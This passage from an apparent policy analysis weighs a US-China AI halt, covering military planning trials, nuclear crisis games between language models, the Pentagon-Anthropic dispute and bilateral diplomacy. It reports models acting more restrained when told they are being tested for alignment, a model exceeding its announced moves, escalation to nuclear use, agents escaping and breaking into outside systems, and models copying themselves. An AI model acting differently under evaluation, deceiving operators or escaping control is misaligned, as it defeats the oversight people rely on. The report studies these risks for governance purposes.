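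It is unclear how soon that point will come. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, and Cotra's simple extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year. Cotra does not treat that as a firm forecast.

A halt is difficult to agree on because the benefits of automated research come before the problems with supervision. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled while people still direct the most important work, so an official can see a faster laboratory that remains under control. The argument about supervision will persuade such an official only if it is about next year's models, and by the time those models arrive, the lead will be worth more.

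It is also weaker for AI in science. If a model proposes a new magnetic sensor, engineers can build and test the design before anyone relies on it. The two governments might therefore accept a trigger limited to automated AI research, which would leave the Genesis Mission and its Chinese counterparts free to use existing models. They would keep these programmes but give up the better scientific tools that the next models would have brought.

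### Company interest and state interest

Most of the evidence on automated AI research is about companies. Anthropic redacted its own research to protect itself from other developers, including American ones. The secrecy shows that the methods have great commercial value. Much less is known about whether the Pentagon or the Chinese military wants them. The NSA reportedly began using Mythos within weeks, but no similar report describes an intelligence agency or defence ministry using models to build better models of its own.

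States are more clearly interested in what the research produces. Both governments fund AI in science and try to keep their most advanced technology from each other. But armed forces may be slow to use the results. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs the technology, and he compared the military to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

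A trigger based on automated AI research would therefore meet different resistance from one based on cyber attack. The strongest objections would probably come from AI companies and from officials who care about the national lead, since few generals yet have a programme to defend. That could make the trigger easier to agree on now than the potential value of automated research suggests. Agreement will get harder as weapons laboratories come to rely on each new model.

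## Military trials and simulations: AI in planning and command

Generals have a greater stake in AI planning than in automated AI research. The US armed forces have publicly tested planning software since 2025, and the results give some idea of what they would lose if strategic planning became a trigger capability.

The phrase "strategic planning" covers at least three things. In staff planning, software drafts outline plans, called courses of action, for officers to compare. A plan might set out which aircraft should attack which targets and by what route. In crisis advice, a model recommends to a president or minister how to respond to a rival. In independent planning, an AI system pursues a goal of its own for weeks or months and changes its plan when people get in the way. Safety researchers worry most about independent planning, because a system would need it to stay out of human control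 for long. Armed forces are mainly trying out AI for staff planning.

A test for independent planning would probably catch the other two as well. It would have to measure whether a model can break a goal into steps, anticipate an opponent, divide up scarce resources and recover when something fails. A good air campaign planner needs all of these skills. China's draft export controls include a threshold for the number of steps into which an agent can split a task. A system that organises an airlift could cross that threshold as easily as one that plots against its owners.

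### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' courses of action with those of military staff. The organisers came from the team developing the service's new command network, so they were testing something they hope to use. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives results for the first two experiments, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the official account of the third.

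| Experiment | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, summer 2025 | Used as the baseline | Seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool |

The DASH-2 tools worked about 400 times as fast as people, but some of their plans would have failed. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the command network, said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air University, the Air Force's centre for officer education, reports that the tools were as accurate as people and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, far more than a commander could read. The experiment did not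 establish how well officers would choose among them.

In DASH-3 the best tool outperformed people in both quality and speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the participants under stress. Most participants had trained only for air operations. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworded the text so that its software could process them. The comparison is also between the best of six companies' tools (97%) and people in general (48%).

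DASH-3 also used unclassified stand-ins for real performance data, and staff simulated bad weather by announcing delays and closed airfields. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in his team's model of planning. If all 13 took equally long, cutting one of them from 19 minutes to one minute would shorten the whole process by about 7%.

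The Air Force has since begun to automate more of the steps. In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, separate tools identified objects, matched them with available forces and drafted courses of action, while a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports a captain's statement that his team could now finish five or six tasks in the time one used to take. That is one officer's impression, and the Air Force had not finished analysing the data. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of a later DASH experiment, gives no results. It describes a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are closer to strategy but much harder to score.

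### Thunderforge

Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit commissioned in March 2025, is meant to plan whole campaigns, whereas the Air Force tools plan individual missions. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Scale AI leads the project, working with Anduril and Microsoft, and the first tools were to go to the American headquarters for the Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) lists their intended uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a region and making strategic assessments. The Pacific headquarters planned to try them against a simulated enemy in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*.

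The one published measure of Thunderforge's usefulness comes from its contractor, Scale AI. *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats a claim that planning teams with AI completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good, and credits the test to an unnamed defence research organisation. The same figure appears in an advertisement for a Scale AI booklet, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The figure deserves little weight without the name of the testers, the number of teams or the way they judged quality. It is still a more plausible estimate of the time a headquarters would save than a 400-fold gain, because officers who work with AI still have to read, argue and agree.

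American commanders want more such tools. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes another, which is meant to suggest targets.

### Chinese papers and tenders

China has published nothing as detailed as the DASH results, so the evidence is mostly research papers and purchase notices. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that researchers at a college of China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" to take the top command role in computer war games, and had used it only in the laboratory. In October 2025 Reuters described a paper in which researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The researchers were evaluating their own system, and its speed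 does not show that its assessments were right.

Reuters also found about a dozen Chinese military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, which again show interest rather than use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a 2024 review of journal articles by Chinese defence writers, many of whom thought China's military data, networks and AI systems were not yet good enough. Both armed forces seem interested in AI planning, but only the American one has published comparisons of AI with human staff.

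### Nuclear crisis games between models

Other researchers have tried to measure the danger of AI in command. This work began with a 2024 study in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries to see whether the models would escalate. The Stanford institute HAI summarised the study in a policy brief.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, staged 21 games between three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. The models took the parts of leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each of them

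1. assessed the situation and its opponent;
2. predicted the opponent's next move;
3. announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match.

Both sides chose at the same time from a list of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one without notifying the opponent.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule raised to the maximum.

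In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every time. When there was a deadline, it always used them and won 75% of games. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem unusually restrained.

League and Dawson (2026), who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the rules of the game cause much of the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes games in which models could write their own moves and set their own aims. The two countries found ways to avoid war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models began using nuclear weapons only when the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson played only a few games of each kind, and they concede that they do not know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

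Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the training text, because writers on nuclear strategy have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat.

This disagreement matters for a halt because the two explanations call for different fixes. If escalation comes from the instructions, armed forces can reduce it by writing better ones, without a new model. If it comes from the training, they may need a differently trained model, which a strict halt would forbid. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the first explanation some support, since two simple changes to the set-up curbed escalation.

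### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne's games are weak evidence of how a human leader would act on a model's advice. In the games, the model plays the leader and its choice takes effect at once. A president can ignore the advice, ask for other options, call an ally or wait, and would risk losing their own family and city. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), though he expects models to increasingly shape human discussions.

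Suppose leaders on their own would threaten nuclear force in a share h of crises, a model would recommend it in a share m, and leaders simply follow the model in a share w. The threat then occurs in

(1 − w) × h + w × m

of crises. If h is 5%, m is 20% and w is one third, advice doubles the rate to 10%. But if leaders distrust the model, w may be close to zero, and an alarming recommendation might even make them more careful. Payne measured something like m under extreme conditions, and nothing in his games bears on w. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) did compare models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, but the experts did not take advice from the models. A better experiment would give human teams the same crisis, supply only some of them with a model's advice, and compare what they did.

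*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to real advice. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor. Eight American and Chinese models recommended a course of action in 151 scenarios, with different countries in the leading role. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation, far less often than Payne's results might suggest. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22% of these answers.

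The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one, so a president who asked only once would not see that the advice varied.

In some of the scenarios, the models had to advise whether to join an agreement limiting nuclear weapons. The Chinese model GLM and Google's Gemini advised against cooperating about 70% of the time, while the Chinese model ERNIE and OpenAI's GPT favoured it in more than half of their answers. The choice was artificially stark because the models had only two options. In a small follow-up that allowed them to reject both, 14 of 24 answers did so and proposed cooperating on conditions. Governments that ask models about a halt agreement may therefore get advice that depends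 on which model they use and how they frame the question.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The trials and games show what military AI can do, but the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence of how a defence ministry reacts when someone else tries to limit its use of AI. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The NSA reportedly won an exemption from the dispute.

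The department said that the law already limits what it may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Its lawyers also argued that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like physical equipment, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A ministry that cannot see inside a model has some reason to worry if the model's maker has views on how it should be used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale the law had not foreseen.

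Although it could have changed suppliers, the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, tried to stop all military suppliers from doing business with the company. Anthropic sued. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026). In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). In August Lin ruled in her final decision that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026).

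Anthropic won the case, but the ruling does not oblige the department to buy anything, and MeriTalk reports that by June the department had already moved about two-thirds of the way off Anthropic's systems. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, insisted that the company was still a designated risk despite a ruling against the label, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

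Neither of Anthropic's exceptions covered staff planning or crisis advice. The Defense Department was willing to replace a leading model, and tried to punish its maker, over two uses that a treaty might well allow. It would probably resist a halt agreement that relied on companies to police how armed forces use their models. Whether it would resist limits that also bound China is harder to predict. The argument about opacity is also a problem for a treaty, because a Chinese inspector would find it no easier to evaluate a model that the department itself cannot evaluate.

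### Whether planning can be a trigger

A treaty could set the trigger at a threshold score on a planning test, but the score would depend heavily on the software around the model. The best DASH-3 tool succeeded partly because its data was carefully prepared. Air University reports that one change to an algorithm in DASH-2 would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A government could have inspectors test a bare model, which would score below the threshold, and add the planning software afterwards. A threshold low enough to catch the bare model would also catch programs that schedule deliveries and factory work.

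Models may also behave differently when their input shows that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war as a country's leader. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7 on a 100-point scale, and it fell for all 20 models. The chance of victory also had less effect on their answers. The extra sentence was an unusually blunt cue, but an inspector's test would also be hard to disguise.

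Another possible trigger is the length of time a system can pursue a goal without human approval. This would distinguish a system that runs a campaign by itself from the Air Force tools, which draft options in seconds for an officer to choose from. But human approval depends on how an army uses a model, so a ministry could require it while inspectors were present and drop it when a war began.

A trigger could instead depend on conduct that no general wants, such as a model hiding its plans from its own operators. But deceiving an enemy is part of a planner's job. In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, then went further than it had announced in most of its more serious moves. An inspector would therefore have to distinguish a model that deceives an opponent on orders from one that deceives the people giving the orders. With a definition that narrow,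 the trigger capability would in effect be loss of control. Planning ability by itself seems too broad to use as a trigger.

The usefulness trials probably make armed forces less willing to accept a limit, because they give officers impressive numbers to quote. Richards and Arrington (2026) already open *The Machine Staff*, their essay on AI planning, with a trial at Nellis Air Force Base. *Media Monitor* notes that American doctrine expects the side that decides faster to win. On that view no commander can accept being the slower one, though two sides that sped up equally would gain little. Armed forces would also lose less from a halt than one might infer from the numbers. The DASH and MASH tools run on existing technology, and much of the recent progress came from connecting them. Armies could keep doing that if a halt stopped only the training of better models.

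The crisis games strengthen the case for human control of nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised such control in some form. But such research on the dangers of today's systems can also increase military demand for the next ones, because a staff officer whose model gives different answers to the same question has a good reason to ask for a better model.

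Planning systems may also become more secret. League and Dawson point out that a government that knows which models its adversary uses, and how those models tend to respond, may be better able to predict the adversary's decisions. A planning test that showed a rival how an army's model responds in a crisis would give away some of that knowledge, so armies would resist the test even if they had no objection to the limit.

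## The diplomatic record between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American trade restrictions. Each country also backed the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly that year, but the American resolution covered only non-military AI.

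Since then the two governments have reached a few understandings that touch on military AI. None limits the training of any model, but they are useful evidence because they are the only limits on military AI that each government has accepted from the other.

### Human control of nuclear launches

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They signed nothing, but each government published its own summary of the meeting, and the two summaries were consistent on nuclear weapons.

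The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software may still interpret radar signals, estimate how many missiles are coming and recommend a response. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so a president might have ten minutes or less to decide. Someone who must decide that quickly, relying on software's assessment of the attack, may not have much real control. The United States had already adopted a broader rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

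Both sides gave up the option of automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union had shown that this option was real by building Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders. A government has the most reason to want such a system if it fears losing its leaders and many of its missiles in a first strike. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it probably gave up slightly more by making the promise. But American policy already ruled out automatic launch, and the Chinese leadership has always kept tight control of its nuclear weapons. Neither country could check the other's compliance without examining some of the other's most secret software.

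### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Press reports said the talks covered the danger of powerful AI in the hands of non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, but did not describe any obligation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opened with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks. Specialists were more doubtful, discussing the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum by Stanford-based DigiChina.

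Keeping AI from terrorists would not weaken either country's military, but it could still require a major concession from China. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and the surest way to keep criminals from getting a model that can break into networks is not to publish it.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced more definite wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two governments' nearly identical statements.

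- Both announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House set the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government set it "in November 2026".
- Both agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "SI incidents", and the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents".

SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement does not use it. The difference is harmless in a dialogue but would matter in a halt agreement. Safety researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability, and a ban on developing it would be much broader if the word covered all AI.

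Economic officials did most of the negotiating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel the weekend before the summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI talks within consultations on the economy and trade. The armed forces have a separate process. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

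### What the incident channel would carry

Nobody has explained publicly which incidents would require an alert. Berkowitz could not tell how serious an incident would have to be or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

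The most detailed account of what China wanted comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), it cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that the September talks had been short of time and that specific issues would have to wait until November. The article sets out three possible topics:

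1. The two sides would work out a common classification of risks, including which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a serious loss of control.
2. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if a country failed to report one.
3. They would place AI in a wider framework that gave China a full part and other countries a voice.

On the second topic, the article argues that the channel must not remain an oral promise. Deadlines and penalties for failing to report would go well beyond what the two governments announced in September.

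An alert could reveal some information of military value. If the United States had told China about the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, it would have revealed that an American laboratory had agents able to break into outside systems. Details such as the agents' method might have told China more. But the United States would have wanted the same warning about a Chinese model heading for American networks. An alert that named the systems at risk without describing the method would give both sides most of the protection while revealing little of military value.

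A harder case arose within weeks. By October, an unreleased Anthropic model had reportedly found a weakness in encryption. The United States told Britain about it but apparently not China. The channel may not have been working yet, and a mathematical discovery is not obviously an "incident". Even so, the episode suggests that the United States might report a model that had escaped control but would be much less willing to report one that had found a new way to read other countries' messages.

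Before the dialogue due in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether their officials also held the dialogue. The official Chinese account of the summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor any result from it.

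### The Shenzhen understanding

The clearest statement of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen is Bessent's CNBC interview the next day. Reuters (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quotes two versions of the commitment, one that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

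These are very different promises. Both navies have warships with guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically once the crew has switched them on, because a person would react too slowly. A rule about "any" military decision could forbid these guns, as well as software that blocks a cyber attack within seconds. The second version would permit both. It would even permit an officer to launch thousands of drones that then chose their own targets, since a human would have been involved in the launch.

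The leaders probably meant the narrower version, which requires them to give up almost nothing. No government wants software to start a war without human approval. A Pentagon directive already requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US Air Force's planning tools would also comply, since officers choose among the options. The understanding would not rule out the fully autonomous weapons at issue in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, as long as the department used them in smaller operations.

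The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That could include AI used by armed forces, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's view rather than as something Trump accepted. China may have agreed to what Bessent described but chosen not to publish it, which would make it easier to interpret the promise as it liked or deny having made one. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

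### Two declarations the powers turned down

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of international summits on military AI in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a nonbinding "blueprint for action."

One passage of the blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is close to the American wording of 2022. China declined the blueprint, though it never said that this passage was the reason. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower version, human control over the decision alone, which did not cover China's warning and planning systems.

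The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and this time both the United States and China declined to sign the joint declaration. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, says that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. The signatories committed to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing, and operator training. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security".

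The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since none wanted to restrict itself more than its adversaries did. This fits arms control theory, but it is a strange explanation for refusing this declaration, which was not binding and let each country withhold whatever it considered sensitive. Reuters also reported that tense relations between the United States and its European allies made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal obligation.

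American behaviour also changed between the two summits. The Biden administration endorsed the Seoul blueprint, and the Trump administration declined the A Coruña principles. A new president with less interest in multilateral agreements explains this more simply than the increase in AI's usefulness to armed forces over those 17 months.

### How the two governments answered calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, leading figures in technology and politics called for AI companies to slow down or accept stricter regulation. At his summit with Xi that month, however, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Berkowitz writes that Trump had said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China.

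Preserving a lead is a good reason to reject limits that apply only to American companies, but a weaker reason to reject a halt that also stops China. Trump's reported remarks do not show whether he would also reject such a halt.

Bessent came closer to a military argument. In the same interview in which he announced the Shenzhen understanding, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyber attacks. He was citing one of the capabilities most likely to be chosen as a trigger for a halt as a reason to go faster. This is consistent with the understanding, since a promise to keep humans involved in major operations doesn't limit how good a model may become at hacking. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

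China's answer was friendlier but no more specific. Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing it (*米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, Xinhua, 2026). His statement did not address the idea of slower development.

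China loses nothing by asking for human control, and it may gain a reputation for responsibility while the United States looks reckless. Xi could also be sincere, because a country that is behind has good reason to want its rival to be careful. We cannot tell from his words alone, since he would probably say the same in either case. Neither government committed to slowing down. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange about testing and incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development".

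### Do the two powers agree only when it costs them little?

The table compares the three agreements with the two refusals. None of the five texts gives either country a way to check on the other.

| Text | Form | United States | China | Military option given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Written, non-binding | Accepted | Declined | Little, apart from some automation in nuclear command |
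| Nuclear launch decisions, November 2024 | Matching summaries | Accepted | Accepted | Automatic retaliation |
| A Coruña principles, February 2026 | Written, non-binding | Declined | Declined | Little, apart from some secrecy |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nearly matching statements | Accepted | Accepted | None so far |
| Human involvement in major operations, November 2026 | American official's spoken account | Accepted | Not mentioned in its official account | Starting a major operation by software alone |

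All three agreements required little military sacrifice, as a sceptic would expect, but so did the texts that the two powers turned down. A small military sacrifice was therefore not enough to secure agreement, and it cannot explain why the governments accepted some texts and declined others.

The form of the agreement seems to have mattered more. China declined a declaration by about 60 countries and then accepted a narrower promise on the same subject from the American president. Both powers declined to affirm human responsibility for AI weapons in A Coruña and then, if Bessent is right, agreed on human involvement nine months later. In each case they preferred a short understanding with their main rival to a longer list of principles that other countries had helped write. The pattern is tentative with so few cases, but it suggests that a halt would have a better chance if the United States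 and China negotiated its core themselves.

A better test of the sceptic's view would be an offer that required both sides to give up something they valued. The closest case in the record is the dispute over chips. China wants better chips, which it would need to catch up with the United States before any halt that stopped both countries at the same level. The United States has not agreed to sell them. Bessent said that Trump took a "very firm line" in Shenzhen. The Nvidia H200, from the company's second tier of AI chips, remained the most advanced chip that China could buy. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) also lists chips among the unresolved disputes. This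 supports the view that governments hold on to what they value most, although the chips have commercial as well as military uses.

Neither the United States nor China has formally proposed an AI halt to the other, so neither has rejected one. The diplomatic record cannot show why they have made no such proposal. It also contains no evidence about an exemption for military programmes, because the two governments have never publicly discussed a limit strict enough to need one.

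### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

A supporter of these agreements could reply that nobody should expect a halt from the first round of talks. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but did not agree on their first limits on long-range missiles until 1972. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, made a similar argument to the Associated Press after the September summit. He saw the new working groups and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stable relations "more durable and institutionalized".

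The agenda in the Yuyuan Tantian article supports this view, because a halt agreement would need much of the same machinery. The two governments would have to

1. agree on what counts as a serious loss of control;
2. promise to report such an event within a fixed time;
3. supply enough evidence for the other side to judge the report;
4. stop training when the event occurs.

The first two steps would give negotiators a definition and a duty to report, which are about half of a trigger clause. Both would be useful even without a halt. But a government would give up much more militarily at the third step, where it has to show its rival what its models can do, and much more again at the fourth. Progress on the early steps would therefore be only modest evidence that the later ones were possible.

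Channels between the United States and China have also often broken down during disputes. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. The Geneva talks on AI had no second round under Biden, and when the two sides met again in September 2026, China's commerce ministry called the meeting their first dialogue on AI. If the incident channel stopped working whenever relations soured, it would be unavailable in the crises for which both governments want it.

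Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Another statement about human control would add little. If they instead agreed to report any escaped model within, say, three days, each would accept a small but real burden and might eventually find out whether the other had complied.

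## Statements, expert assessments and surveys: dangers both sides fear

A duty to report escaped models is of little use unless both governments regard an escape as a danger to themselves. Their published documents are some evidence of what they fear, though a government gives up almost nothing by issuing a warning.

### What each government names

China's main text on the subject is its AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024, guided by the country's internet regulator. Version 2.0 (2025) warns that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, start "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating" and compete with people for control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) also quotes its warning that terrorists could use AI to design and make biological weapons.

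The framework is not binding. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 but cannot tell how the Communist Party ranks them. Control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. Still, Sheehan and Singer think the drafters were writing mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies, which makes the text better evidence of real concern than a speech at the United Nations.

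TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already showing signs of accelerating its own improvement, and raises the question of whether people will be able to foresee and control how it develops. It also makes innovation the first priority and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks. A Chinese law scholar told state television that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick (央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). Binding rules may follow, because in July 2026, according to a Chinese industry bulletin, the government began work on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents and promised to speed up a general AI law.

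The American government's stated fears have changed with the president. President Biden's 2023 order on AI listed evading human control among the possible dangers of the most powerful models. President Trump replaced that order in 2025 with one to sustain American dominance in AI (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). His AI Action Plan of July 2025 names cyber attacks and biological weapons as risks of frontier models. It also calls for research on controlling AI, partly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. The White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

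| Danger | Chinese official texts | American official texts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Named since 2024; preventing it became a guiding principle in 2025 | Named in the revoked order of 2023; the 2025 plan calls for research on control |
| Self-replication | Named in 2024 and 2025 as a future possibility | A 2024 memorandum ordered tests for a related ability; not in the 2025 plan |
| Biological weapons in private hands | Named; developers should keep weapons data out of training | Named; the 2025 plan calls for model tests and screening of DNA orders |
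| AI in nuclear command | Left mainly to diplomats and leaders | Covered by Pentagon policy and by Congress |

None of these texts ranks the four dangers. China's framework has five grades of risk, up to "extremely serious", according to SESEC, a European standards office in China. But the grades depend on how capable an AI system is, where people use it and how widely, so they do not show which danger officials fear most.

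Spending would be better evidence, but neither government publishes comparable budgets for the four dangers. Publicly known work includes CAISI's testing of models for the US government and a 2024 Fudan University experiment in which two openly available models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of laboratory trials. The models faced few obstacles in those trials, and a university experiment is weak evidence of Beijing's priorities.

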